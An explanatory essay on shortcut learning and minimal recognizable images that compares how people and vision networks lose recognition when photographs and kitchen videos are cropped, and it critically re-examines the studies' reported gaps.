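# Should vision models be trained to rely on the same minimal cues as people?

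## What a cue is and why it might matter which ones a model uses

A vision model is a computer program that describes a picture or video, most often by naming the object or action it shows. People can name objects from very little. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, found crops of photographs so small that cutting them slightly more left most viewers unable to name the object. Models often succeed and fail on different crops than people do. Some researchers treat that as a fault to correct, and Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, propose training models on minimal video clips so that they rely on the same cues as people. Others reply that such training would only impose the limits of human sight on a machine that need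 not share them.

### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a vision model that picks one label from a fixed list. It receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and end with one score per label. Millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what the arithmetic does. The weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless.

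Training adjusts the network's weights using photographs that people have already labelled. The network turns its scores for each photograph into probabilities that add up to one. A formula called the loss then measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the photograph shows a cup and the network puts a probability of 0.9 on "cup", the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. The training procedure works out whether a slight increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, moves each weight a little in that direction, and goes on to the next photographs.

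A cue is any property of the input that can inform a decision, such as the outline of a cup's handle, the glaze, the kitchen or a hand around the cup. Nothing in the formula refers to what a cup is, so a network can learn to use any of these. If most cups in the collection stand on kitchen counters and few other objects do, tiles and taps predict "cup" almost as well as a handle does, and a network that uses the tiles also lowers its loss. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a network may use the lake to recognize ducks.

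Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two reasons why a network relies on one cue rather than another. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input, which depends partly on the cue's size. The kitchen fills most of the photograph and the handle takes up only a small corner, so a network may rely on the kitchen even where the handle predicts the label more reliably.

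The standard test is to check the trained network on photographs held back from the same collection. This catches a network that has merely memorized its training pictures, but it can't distinguish a handle rule from a kitchen rule, because the cups in the held-back photographs are in kitchens too. Only pictures that break the pairing, such as a cup on a lawn or a kitchen without a cup, can separate the two rules. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people use the model.

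In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trace many failures of neural networks to shortcuts, but add that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". For a program that sorts holiday-rental photographs by room, the tiles would be the intended cue and the cup would be a shortcut. A network cannot learn from the training pictures alone which of the two its makers intended. Scale has not solved this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 misleading correlations that large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, frequently rely on.

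### Presence, encoding and reliance

A photograph can contain a kitchen without the model's answer depending on it. Cue reliance is how much a decision changes when someone removes or alters the cue. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write it as a subtraction:

reliance on a cue = score for the label on the original picture − score for the same label on the picture without the cue

Suppose a model's score for "cup" is 9 on the full photograph, 8 after an editor paints out the handle, and 4 after the editor replaces the kitchen with plain grey. Reliance is the drop in score, so it is 1 for the handle and 5 for the kitchen. The top label may remain "cup" in all three pictures, so a model can depend heavily on a cue even if removing it doesn't change the answer. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, apply the same idea to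 whole collections by suppressing one kind of cue in every picture and measuring the share of accuracy that remains. They also distinguish reliance from preference, because a model may favour one cue when two conflict simply because that cue is more conspicuous.

A network may encode information without using it. Researchers can often train a small second program to tell from a network's internal activity whether the picture shows a kitchen, but success proves only that the information is there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) warns that some readable information inside a network has no effect on its output, and that such a program may be able to read little from the parts that do affect it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction for human vision, where many brain areas carry information about an object's category but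 only some of them predict how a person will categorize it.

People use context too, but they rely on it less than networks do. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people respond faster to an object in its expected surroundings, and that their performance drops much less than that of networks when those surroundings are missing. Some reliance on context is correct. As long as cups and kitchens tend to appear together, an ideal classifier would use the kitchen as evidence of a cup, so Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that as bias.

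Cropping is one way to remove cues for human viewers. A minimal image (a "minimal recognizable configuration", or MIRC, in research papers) is a crop that at least half of viewers recognize, even though fewer than half recognize any one of its slightly reduced versions. These reduced versions are called sub-minimal images. The recognition gap is the recognition rate on the minimal image minus the rate on its sub-minimal version. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* gives an example in which the rates are 0.9 and 0.2, so the gap is 0.7. If the minimal image of a cup includes the point where the handle meets the rim, and the sub-minimal image lacks only that point, viewers were relying on it.

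An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, designed to make a network misclassify it. For a photograph of a cup, an attacker can compute which tiny shift in each pixel would most reduce the network's score for "cup". The altered photograph looks almost the same to a person, but the network labels it "toaster". In adversarial training, developers train the network on perturbed pictures so that its answer stays the same. Robustness means staying accurate under a disturbance, such as an adversarial perturbation, an image corruption like blur or noise, or a distribution shift. A model that withstands one of these can fail under another, so calling a model robust is of little use without naming the disturbance.

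### Four meanings of "the same cues"

A model might depend on the same places in an image as people do. Researchers check this with importance maps, which show how much each part of an image matters to a decision. To make the map for people, volunteers mark the parts they find informative. For a model, a calculation estimates how much the model's score would change if each part of the image were changed. If both maps are brightest at an object's handle, for example, the model and the volunteers rely on the same place.

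A person and a network can rely on the same part of an image but use different kinds of features, since a handle has an outline, a surface and a colour all in one spot. Burgert and colleagues define shape as the information in contours and spatial arrangement, texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and colour as chromatic information independent of both. A person who uses the outline of the handle and a network that uses its glaze would have the same importance map.

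A model can also resemble people in which pictures it represents as similar. People judge a coffee mug to be more like a glass of water than like a computer, an example from Robbins's *AI’s vision problem*. A network represents each picture as a long list of internal activity values, and two pictures are alike for the network to the extent that their lists are alike. Representational alignment is the degree to which a model's internal representations of a set of inputs resemble those of people or brains. (Value alignment, whether a system pursues the goals people intend, is a separate matter.) Researchers commonly measure representational alignment by tabulating the similarity of every pair of pictures in the model, making a second table from people's judgements or brain recordings, and correlating the two.

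That correlation can mislead in both directions. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so two systems that rely on different features can look well aligned, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) caution in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe the reverse case in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, where representations that do the same job equally well produce different tables.

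The remaining candidate is the pattern of which pictures each gets right and wrong. A person and a model may each name 80% of pictures correctly and get the same 20% wrong, or quite different pictures. By chance alone, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) divide the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the person and the model agree on 84% of pictures, this measure is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

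Such patterns give indirect evidence about which features a model uses. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) argues that if a distortion impairs a model's performance more than people's, the model relies more than they do on whatever the distortion destroys, and that if it impairs the model's performance less, the model uses something people do not.

Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on another. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for matching outputs, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) treats overlap in image regions and agreement on similarity as separate kinds of likeness. Training methods also differ in their targets. Training on people's importance maps targets where in the image a model finds its cues, training towards shape targets the kind of feature it uses, and training on similarity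 judgements targets the similarities between its internal representations. Experiments with minimal images mostly compare patterns of success and failure.

### The argument for matching

The case for matching starts from the fact that, in everyday object recognition, the correct label is what people see. A photograph counts as a picture of a cup because viewers see a cup in it. A change that nobody can see therefore doesn't alter the correct label. If such a change switches a model's answer from "cup" to "toaster", the new answer is an error, however regular the pixel pattern behind it. A model that used only human cues would not make that error, because the change would not affect any cue it depended on.

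In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turn this reasoning into a requirement for safety-critical vision systems such as those in self-driving cars. An alteration that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the system's. In one form of the requirement, the system's accuracy must not fall within the range of alteration that people tolerate. In the other, its labels must stay the same within that range. For artificial frost on pictures of cars, the accuracy form applies up to 0.84 on a scale of visual change where 0 means no visible loss of quality.

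This requirement only obliges a model to ignore what people ignore. A model that recognizes a cup from a sub-minimal image still meets it, so anyone who wants models to fail where people fail needs another reason.

One possible reason for models to use the same cues as people is distribution shift. A cup still has its handle when it is outside the kitchen, and people have seen cups in so many settings that the cues they use probably still work in new ones. This is a plausible guess about human cues in general, but unlike the argument about invisible changes, it does not follow from the meaning of the label.

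### Three objections

A model can rely on the same part of an image as a person but use different information from it. The pixels of the handle carry its outline and glaze, but also faint traces of the camera and the file's compression. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes these traces as cues that people largely cannot see. A network could match the human importance map perfectly and still base its answer on them, so an invisible change to the handle could still flip the answer. The argument for matching assumes that a model's answer depends only on what people perceive, and none of the four kinds of likeness guarantees that. Athreya and Malladi stress that even identical answers can come from quite different ways of organizing a picture.

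What people see in an image doesn't always determine the correct label. A viewer's impression can settle whether a picture shows a cup, but not whether a camera took it or an AI system generated it. According to Stojnić and colleagues, the same sensitivity to pixel-level traces that can make a model worse at identifying objects partly explains why some models are good at detecting generated images. The same problem arises in medicine when a later test, rather than the look of the scan, establishes the disease. Geirhos and colleagues concede that in medical and safety-critical work the aim may be to improve on human performance. An invisible pattern can also be a shortcut, so this objection supports relying on invisible cues only when someone has shown that they stay reliable in use.

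Human sight also has limits that a model need not share. People viewing a chart can distinguish only about six to twelve groups of points by colour, according to earlier perception studies cited by Athreya and Malladi, and computers have no comparable limit. If a sub-minimal image of a cup still contains enough information to identify it, a model that discards this information gives up correct answers in order to resemble people. Defenders of matching can answer that this extra information is often like the kitchen cue, useful only while the setting stays the same. Which side is right about a given cue depends on whether the cue still works when the model moves from training to use, which has to be tested.

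### What to ask of each attempt

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) observes that many studies assume, on intuition, that closer alignment improves performance. Testing that assumption means asking whether human-like cues made the model more robust, against which disturbance, and how they affected its accuracy on ordinary pictures. If the objection from human limits is right, accuracy should fall, whereas *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) holds that alignment with human vision need not reduce performance.

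Shared cues might improve oversight, meaning people's ability to predict, notice and correct a model's errors, because a person can anticipate mistakes that resemble their own. But people can predict some errors without sharing the model's cues. A supervisor who knows that a classifier relies on kitchen backgrounds to recognize cups can predict that it will miss a cup on a lawn, even if the supervisor doesn't use that cue in the same way. Sharing cues could also make errors harder to catch, since a supervisor may be less likely to notice mistakes they would make themselves.

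## The smallest image crops people can recognize

Ullman and colleagues wanted to know which features people need in order to recognize an object. A whole photograph contains so much redundant information that losing one feature makes little difference, but in a crop that people can only just recognize, losing one can matter a great deal. The researchers therefore searched for these minimal images, starting with ten greyscale photographs, each showing a different kind of object, such as an eagle, an aeroplane or a pair of glasses.

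### How to find a minimal image

The researchers made five versions of each photograph, each reduced by about 20% by cropping it or lowering its resolution. They asked new viewers to name the object in each version. If at least half succeeded, the researchers reduced that version in five ways again and tested the results on more new viewers. Otherwise, they stopped. A crop that passed the test while all five of its reduced versions failed was a minimal image.

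Each crop needed new viewers because someone who has already seen the whole eagle may recognize its wing in a crop that means nothing to other people. Each person therefore saw only one crop from each photograph, for as long as they liked, and took part only once. Testing 3,553 crops this way required about 14,000 people, whom the researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers smoothly enlarged every crop to 100 by 100 pixels so that none would be hard to recognize just because it was small on the screen.

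The minimal images averaged about 15 distinct points of brightness to a side, or roughly 225 in all, while the full photographs had 50 to a side, or 2,500. Each photograph contained about 15 different minimal images on average, which helps to explain why people can recognize partly hidden objects. If something covers the eagle's head, people may still recognize it from the wing.

The procedure does not guarantee a large recognition gap. A crop that 51% of viewers recognize would count as minimal if 49% recognized its best reduced version, and the gap could be as small as 0.02. The experiments nevertheless found large gaps. The steepest of the five drops from a minimal image to its reduced versions averaged 0.57.

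Large gaps also mean that viewers agree. If each person stopped recognizing the object at a different point, the share who recognized it would fall gradually as the crop shrank. In the Weizmann Institute's account of the research, *Less than Meets the Eye*, Ullman says that when a minimal image loses a little detail, "everybody suddenly loses the ability to identify the object", and he takes this as a hint that object recognition is hardwired. Shared experience could also produce this agreement, since most people have seen many aeroplanes and glasses from much the same angles.

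### The first comparison with models

Ullman and colleagues then gave minimal and sub-minimal images to five computer models. One imitated the early stages of processing in the primate visual system, three used older computer-vision methods, and one was a deep convolutional network, a neural network that scans an image with small filters. All were among the best of their kind at the time. The average recognition gap was 0.14 for the models and 0.71 for people. (The human figure is higher than 0.57, presumably because the pairs of crops in this comparison had steeper drops than average.)

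A model can have a small gap because it recognizes both versions of an image or because it recognizes neither. The models of 2016 were worse than people at recognizing minimal images, so their small gap was not a sign of better vision. Even after training on minimal images, they did not reach human accuracy on them. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lacked.

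If that conclusion were right, models would lack something that recognition requires, which would be a strong reason to train them on the cues in minimal images. But the experiment only tested crops where people's performance drops sharply, so it didn't show whether models' performance also drops sharply for crops from other parts of the image.

### Crops that flip a network's answer

In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) looked for those limits using the networks VGG-16, Inception and ResNet and 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A network can classify thousands of crops in the time a person takes to look at a few, so they could test every square crop of a given size instead of following one branch at a time. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five highest-scoring ones.

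For each crop, they recorded whether the network was right or wrong. They then compared it with nearly identical crops, made by shifting the crop window one pixel or making its sides two pixels shorter. In a photograph 400 pixels high, for example, a crop a fifth as high would shrink from 80 pixels to 78. If such a change turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, they counted the crop as fragile.

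Fragile crops were common, and ResNet was the worst affected. When the crop's side was 20% of the photograph's shorter side, nearly 8% of crops had at least one two-pixel reduction that flipped the outcome. Even at 80%, where the crop covers most of the picture, the figure was almost 2%. For about 0.4% of the smaller crops, every slight reduction flipped the outcome, which makes these crops the closest equivalent of human minimal images.

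About half of the flips went from wrong to right, so cutting a sliver off the picture was about as likely to help the network as to harm it. This suggests that the flips often had a cause other than the loss of useful information.

To find out whether people notice these changes, Srivastava and colleagues randomly chose 40 pairs of crops in which the smaller version made a network fail. They showed the two versions to separate groups of 20 people, who each chose from ten broad categories. People's success rates on the two versions differed by 14.5 percentage points on average. The networks' confidence in the correct label differed by 56 points on the same pairs. Success rate and confidence are not quite the same measure, but the change clearly affected people much less than the networks.

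Fragile crops resemble adversarial perturbations because a barely visible change produces a different answer, but no attacker is involved and every pixel comes from an ordinary photograph. They are a problem for the requirement Hu and colleagues proposed for safety-critical systems, which is that a system's decisions should not change when an image is altered in a way that doesn't affect people's decisions. The researchers also found examples in YOLO, a widely used program that draws boxes around objects. Moving its input window by one pixel could change both the boxes and their labels.

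One possible explanation was that networks are sensitive to where an object sits in the frame. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, by changing a network's pooling. Pooling keeps the strongest response within an area and discards its exact position. When they placed 12-pixel images on a black background and moved them by one pixel, the network's classification changed in 75% of cases with a small pooling area and in only 10% with the largest. But about 65% of 12-pixel crops remained fragile with the largest area. Moving a crop window shifts the object within the frame and also adds a row of pixels at one edge and removes a row at the other.

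The researchers also tried to reduce the fragility through training. They added small crops to the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and in separate runs they used standard techniques that discourage a network from memorizing its training data. Both approaches made the network more accurate on crops and reduced the number of fragile ones, by more than 12% at the crop size where the effect was largest, but many remained. A network that processed images sharply at the centre and with blur around it, like the human eye, also did somewhat better but stayed far from the human level. The researchers chose the added crops without regard to what people recognize, so the improvement did not come from human cues. These training experiments used a small network on tiny pictures, so they provide little evidence of how much the same methods would help a large one.

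### The selection problem

A network can thus abruptly stop recognizing an object, just as people do. In 2020, Funke, Borowski and colleagues tested how large a network's gap would be if they searched for its minimal images the way Ullman and colleagues had searched for people's. Their paper, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, used BagNet-33, a network that can handle very small images because it combines evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels.

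Their program started with a whole picture that the network classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. It cropped the picture or lowered its resolution, kept the version on which the network did best, and repeated the process. When every reduced version fell below 0.5, the last successful crop counted as the network's minimal image. The program then calculated how far the network's probability dropped between the minimal image and the best of its reduced versions. For the photograph of glasses, the drop was 0.9999 − 0.0002 = 0.9997.

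The network's average gap was 0.99 on the original photographs from 2016, and gaps were also large on a subset of ImageNet. The earlier figure of 0.14 came from testing models on crops at the limits of human recognition, and there was no reason to expect a model's own limit to fall at the same crops.

Searching for the smallest recognizable crop can make whichever system guided the search look uniquely sensitive to small reductions in size. Suppose people can name a cup from crops down to 30 pixels wide, while a network needs at least 45. Someone searching for the human limit will compare a 30-pixel crop with a 29-pixel one. People's success drops sharply between the two, but the network already fails on both, so its gap in success is close to zero. Someone searching for the network's limit will compare 45 pixels with 44 and find a large gap for the network and almost none for people, who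 recognize both crops.

The human gap is a difference between two shares of viewers, whereas BagNet-33's gap of 0.99 is a difference between two probabilities that the network assigns to a label. Neural networks often put nearly all their probability on one label, so a change of answer can be enough to produce a gap close to one. The larger figure therefore does not mean that the network's limits are sharper than people's. But the retest shows that a small gap on human minimal images is no evidence that a network lacks sharp limits.

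Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) reported a similar result in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*. They trained sixteen networks of identical design, one for each of sixteen patch sizes from 2 to 32 pixels, on small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of object. Each network scored all the patches in a picture and classified the picture by the highest-scoring one. The researchers then looked for patches that were classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.5, but for which the probability was below 0.5 on all nine of the patches inside them that were two pixels smaller. The probability of correct classification fell by an average of 0.64 between such a patch and the best of its nine smaller ones.

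Their results also show that average accuracy can hide sharp drops in how well networks recognize individual pictures. In 3,492 of 5,000 pictures, a single reduction in patch size cut confidence in the correct label by more than 0.5. But the drop came at a different size in each picture, so accuracy over all the pictures declined smoothly as the patches shrank.

When Fonaryov and Lindenbaum tested their networks on the human minimal images of an aeroplane and a bird, recognition fell by an average of only 0.11 between the minimal and sub-minimal images, close to the 0.14 found in 2016. They suggest the drop was small because the networks had an easier task. A person looking at a crop must choose among all the objects they know, whereas these networks had ten options. A patch of wing too small to tell an eagle from everything else may still be enough to tell a bird from a frog or a car. The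 network would then also recognize the sub-minimal image, so the drop would be small.

An observation the researchers made while preparing their tests supports this explanation. When cars and trucks were both possible answers, the networks could not tell them apart from small patches, perhaps because both have wheels, and tended to settle on one of them. The researchers replaced the confusing categories but did not systematically vary the number of possible answers. They also tested human minimal images from only two photographs, and had to estimate those images by hand from the published article.

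The gaps closely follow the choice of crops. The measures differ between rows, so only the broad pattern is meaningful.

| Experiment | Whose limits determined the crops | Gap for people | Gap for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullman and colleagues | People's | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, human minimal images | People's | – | 0.11 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Networks' | 0.145 | 0.56 |
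| Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, network patches | Networks' | – | 0.64 |
| *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* | A network's | – | 0.99 |

### What remains of the 2016 claim

The retest refutes the claims that models are insensitive to precise arrangements of features and that the features people rely on are critical for recognition. Funke and colleagues point out that people do badly on crops that networks select, so by the same reasoning people would lack features critical for recognition, which is absurd. Networks also recognize ordinary photographs very well without the supposedly critical features.

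There is stronger evidence that people and networks reach their limits at different crops. Srivastava and colleagues mapped the networks' fragile crops in six of the original photographs and compared them with human minimal images of the same size. The locations overlapped by less than 6% in every photograph. In the picture of the eagle, the human minimal images centred on the head and wing, while the network's fragile crops were mostly background. The networks had 13.4 fragile crops per photograph, compared with 5.3 minimal images for people, but these counts are hard to compare because the human search removed a fifth of the crop at each step and the network search removed only two pixels.

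Models do not need human cues to recognize objects from small crops, so that ability is not a reason to train them on those cues. But they depend on background and on changes too slight for people to notice, which is still a reason to ask whether different cues would make them more reliable. Minimal images can show which cues people use, but not that those cues work better in new conditions.

All of these model results are out of date, since the networks are from the 2010s and the 2016 comparison included methods that deep learning has since displaced. Yet *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain* (Casile, Cordier and colleagues, 2025) repeats the original claim that state-of-the-art models cannot account for the drop in human recognition, and cites the 2016 tests.

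No published study appears to have tested the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 on minimal images, although a less prominent one may exist. The nearest evidence is *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), which used 51 tests from psychology and neurology to compare three leading models with healthy adults. The models excelled at straightforward object recognition, but on many tests of simpler visual abilities they did badly enough that a person with the same scores would be considered to have a clinically significant deficit. This makes it plausible that such models still recognize objects differently from people, but it does not show which crops they would fail on. Researchers have also extended the method to minimal videos, for which newer comparisons exist.

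### How people recognize a minimal image

People usually recognize objects almost at once, but minimal images take them much longer. Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, showed ten minimal images to 332 students for different lengths of time. In some conditions a scrambled version of the crop followed immediately, to prevent viewers from continuing to process the image after it had gone. Under those conditions, recognition rose steadily with viewing time:

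| Viewing time | Minimal images recognized |
|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds, then scrambled image | 18% |
| 0.5 seconds, then scrambled image | 45% |
| 1 second, then scrambled image | 50% |
| 2 seconds, then scrambled image | 60% |
| Unlimited | 69% |

By comparison, other students recognized 73% of full photographs after a twentieth of a second. Crops slightly larger than the minimal ones fell in between, with viewers recognizing 93% of them given unlimited time but only 34% in a fifth of a second. Viewers in the 2016 study had unlimited time, so the study compared people who could inspect each image at length with models that have no equivalent of a longer look.

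Whether a crop counts as a minimal image depends on the viewers and viewing conditions as well as the picture. People recognized the same ten minimal images 80% of the time online and 69% of the time in the laboratory, where the images' size on the screen was fixed. In the laboratory, the crop of a suit was recognized only 46% of the time, even with unlimited viewing time, so it would not have qualified as a minimal image there.

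Benoni and colleagues doubt that eye movements cause the delay, since the crops were small and appeared at the centre of vision. They propose that people first form a guess about the object and then check it against the image by looking for its parts. In the crop of the suit, viewers can point out the tie, the shirt and the jacket. A full photograph provides enough evidence for a quick answer without this check.

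Eye movements nevertheless seem to help people recognize minimal images. Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar (2021), in *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations*, measured recognition rates of 80% for minimal images and 24% for sub-minimal ones when people could look freely for three seconds. In one pilot test, they moved the image with the eye so that it stayed still on the retina, and recognition of minimal images fell to 30%. In another, they asked people to keep looking at a cross in the middle, and recognition fell to 32%. Each pilot had only five participants.

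These results are hard to reconcile with those of Benoni and colleagues, who also told participants to keep looking at a central mark but found a recognition rate of 60% after two seconds. Perhaps those participants moved their eyes anyway, as the experiment relied on instructions and a chinrest to keep them in position. The disagreement may also be partly about what eye movements do. Gruber and colleagues found no particular spots that successful viewers looked at more often. They argue that the eye's small, constant movements matter because they shift the image across the retina and so change the signals that its cells send. Using a computer model of those signals, they could tell successful attempts from unsuccessful ones 81% of the time, with the best result at the eye's fourth pause, about two and a half seconds in. Eye speed alone did not predict success.

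In *Minimal Recognizable Configurations Elicit Category-selective Responses in Higher Order Visual Cortex*, Holzinger, Ullman and colleagues (2019) used brain scans to study regions that respond more strongly to faces, objects or places. According to Benoni and colleagues' summary, minimal images raised activity in the regions for their category much as full pictures did.

Casile and colleagues recorded the timing of such activity more directly, through 1,752 electrodes implanted in 12 people with epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. When participants viewed minimal images, the frontal lobe at first had a stronger statistical influence on the temporal lobe, which contains areas for recognizing objects, than the reverse. After about 0.3 seconds, the temporal lobe's influence became the stronger one. With sub-minimal images, which participants failed to recognize, only the influence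 from temporal to frontal areas appeared. This fits the idea that the brain makes a guess and checks it against the image. However, the analysis of direction used data from six participants and measured correlation over time, not the route the signals took.

Even if people rely on such feedback, models may not need it. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's networks produced sharp drops in a single pass from input to answer. Funke and colleagues add that any network with feedback loops that runs for a limited time can be rewritten as a longer network without loops.

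The same electrode study also shows that a sub-minimal image can contain more usable information than its recognition rate suggests. Participants saw the sub-minimal images first, then the minimal images, then the full photographs, and finally the same sub-minimal images again. On the second viewing, their recognition rate was 78 percentage points higher and almost matched the rate for minimal images. Participants now knew what to look for. They also had fewer answers to consider because each block contained only two kinds of object, and a network choosing among ten labels has a similar advantage. A model that recognizes a sub-minimal image may therefore be using information that people could also use if they had the same short list of possible answers.

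## Kitchen videos cropped until people fail

Recognizing an action can depend on movement as well as on what is in the picture, so Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman, in *Minimal videos* (2020), extended the search for minimal images to 18 short clips of people rowing, mopping, typing and playing instruments. They cropped each clip, lowered its resolution or removed frames, and asked 30 new viewers at each step to name the object and the action. Each of the 20 minimal clips they found had two grey frames, about 20 pixels wide on average, that alternated every half second. On average, 71% of viewers recognized these clips, compared with 28% after further cropping or loss of resolution and 16% when only one frame remained. Only 27% recognized the two frames when they were shown side by side without movement, so viewers needed the movement as well as the contents of both frames. C3D, one of the best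 video networks of the time, did not give the right action as its top answer for any of the 20 clips.

### How the researchers reduced the clips

In March 2026, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues applied this method to first-person video, filmed with head-mounted cameras. The hands and the objects they handle are close to the camera, while the rest of the room moves in and out of view. The team took 36 clips from EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a large public collection of videos of people cooking and cleaning at home. The clips average 2.35 seconds and cover 14 verbs, such as "open", "pour", "wash" and "put".

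Half of the 36 clips are Easy, meaning that a video network called MOFO gave the correct verb more than 60% of its confidence. The other half are Hard, meaning that the correct verb was not among MOFO's top five answers. *Seeing Just Enough* (Rybansky, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues, 2026), which gives more detail on the human side of the experiment, reports that the team used only clips that viewers had named consistently when they saw the whole action, a test that 96 of 237 candidates passed. Even the Hard clips are therefore clear to people when uncropped.

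The researchers made four overlapping crops of each clip, one from each corner. The first round removed 40% of the frame and each later round removed 30% of what was left. About 20 new viewers watched each crop in a loop for as long as they liked, then typed the action and the object in up to three words. The researchers used a program based on language models to check whether each answer was close enough in meaning to the one from viewers of the whole clip. If more than half of the viewers succeeded, the researchers cropped again, for up to seven rounds. They ended with 474 minimal clips, each covering an average of 3.6% of the original frame.

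The study had 4,360 participants, but this was too few to test every crop. The researchers assumed that if viewers failed to recognize a crop, people would also fail on any crop entirely inside it, so nobody saw nearly half of the crops that count as unrecognizable. The assumption is reasonable for people, whose recognition rarely recovered on smaller crops in a pilot test, but it makes the exact set of minimal clips less certain than one might expect from the number of participants.

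To test the role of time, the team then divided each minimal clip into five blocks and shuffled them so that no two neighbouring blocks stayed together. A shuffled clip contains the same frames, but the action is out of order.

The researchers ran the same clips through one model, Side4Video. It combines a large image network, whose weights stay fixed, with a small network trained to process sequences of frames. They trained the model on 67,179 other clips from the same collection. It takes eight frames spread evenly over a clip and outputs a probability for each possible verb.

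### What people and the model lost

For people, the recognition gap is the same measure as for still images. For the model, it is the drop in confidence in the correct verb, so a negative value means that the model did better on the reduced clip. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues report these averages:

| Change to the minimal clip | People | Side4Video |
|---|---|---|
| One more crop | 0.373 | −0.037 |
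| Shuffled time blocks | 0.247 | −0.038 |

One more crop lowered people's recognition rate sharply for every verb, from 31 percentage points for "turn on" to 43 for "close". Shuffling lowered it less on average, but still pushed 345 of the 474 minimal clips (73%) below the recognition threshold. The researchers are therefore too generous when they describe people as robust to shuffling when the important parts of the picture remain.

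Shuffling affected the model differently depending on the action. Its confidence rose for 60% of the clips of washing, cutting and peeling, which look much the same in any order. It rose for only 26% of the clips of actions such as opening, closing and taking, where order matters more. For "turn on", the model lost 19 points and people lost 15, so the model does make some use of order.

The negative averages for the model are doubtful. The researchers describe its gaps after one more crop as predominantly negative, but in their breakdown by verb the gap is positive for eleven verbs, zero for one and negative for two. The lowest value is −2.3 points, for "close", so no weighted average of the verbs could be −3.7. The simple average across verbs is +3.8.

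The results for shuffled clips have the same problem. The researchers give a gap of about +5 points for the 406 clips of actions in which order matters more and about −3 points for the other 68. These imply an average of about +3.9, but the reported average is −3.8. Most likely, someone reversed a sign and the model lost about four points in both tests. Alternatively, the averages may include clips missing from the breakdown, which covers only minimal clips on which the model's confidence passed a threshold.

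The team's earlier paper on the same clips and model, *Human vs. Machine Minds* (2025), adds to the doubt because the model's gap has the opposite sign there for ten of the fourteen verbs. For "take", the gap is −19 points on Easy clips and −9 on Hard ones in the 2025 paper, but +15 in the 2026 paper. The 2025 paper defines the gap differently, as a change in the share of clips that pass a confidence threshold. That could alter the size of the gaps, but it is unlikely to reverse their sign for most verbs.

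Whichever sign is right, the model changed by about four points on average, while people lost 37. This still supports the claim that people lost much more at these crops, but not the claim that the model generally improves as the picture shrinks.

### How much of the difference comes from the method

As with still images, the researchers chose crops at the limit of human recognition, which partly accounts for the large human gap. Chance adds to it, because 20 viewers give only a rough estimate of how many people can recognize a crop. If exactly half of all people can recognize a crop, and exactly half can recognize its smaller version, the true gap is zero, but the measured rates will still vary between groups of 20. If researchers then keep only the pairs in which the larger crop reaches one half and the smaller one does not, their average measured gap will be about 0.18.

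The measured gap of 0.373 is about twice that, so chance cannot explain all of it. Rybansky and colleagues also report that recognition fell by an average of 24 points per cropping step for Easy clips and 28 for Hard ones, when steps far from the limit are included. People are therefore sensitive to cropping in general, but less so than the 37-point gap suggests.

Shuffling is a somewhat fairer comparison, because the researchers shuffled every minimal clip and kept all the results. People still lost 25 points and the model only about four. But these clips, too, were barely recognizable to people before shuffling, and nobody has searched for the model's own minimal clips. Cropping did sometimes make the model fail. Over all the cropping steps, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues counted 866 cases in which its answer changed from right to wrong, and 257 in which it changed from wrong to right.

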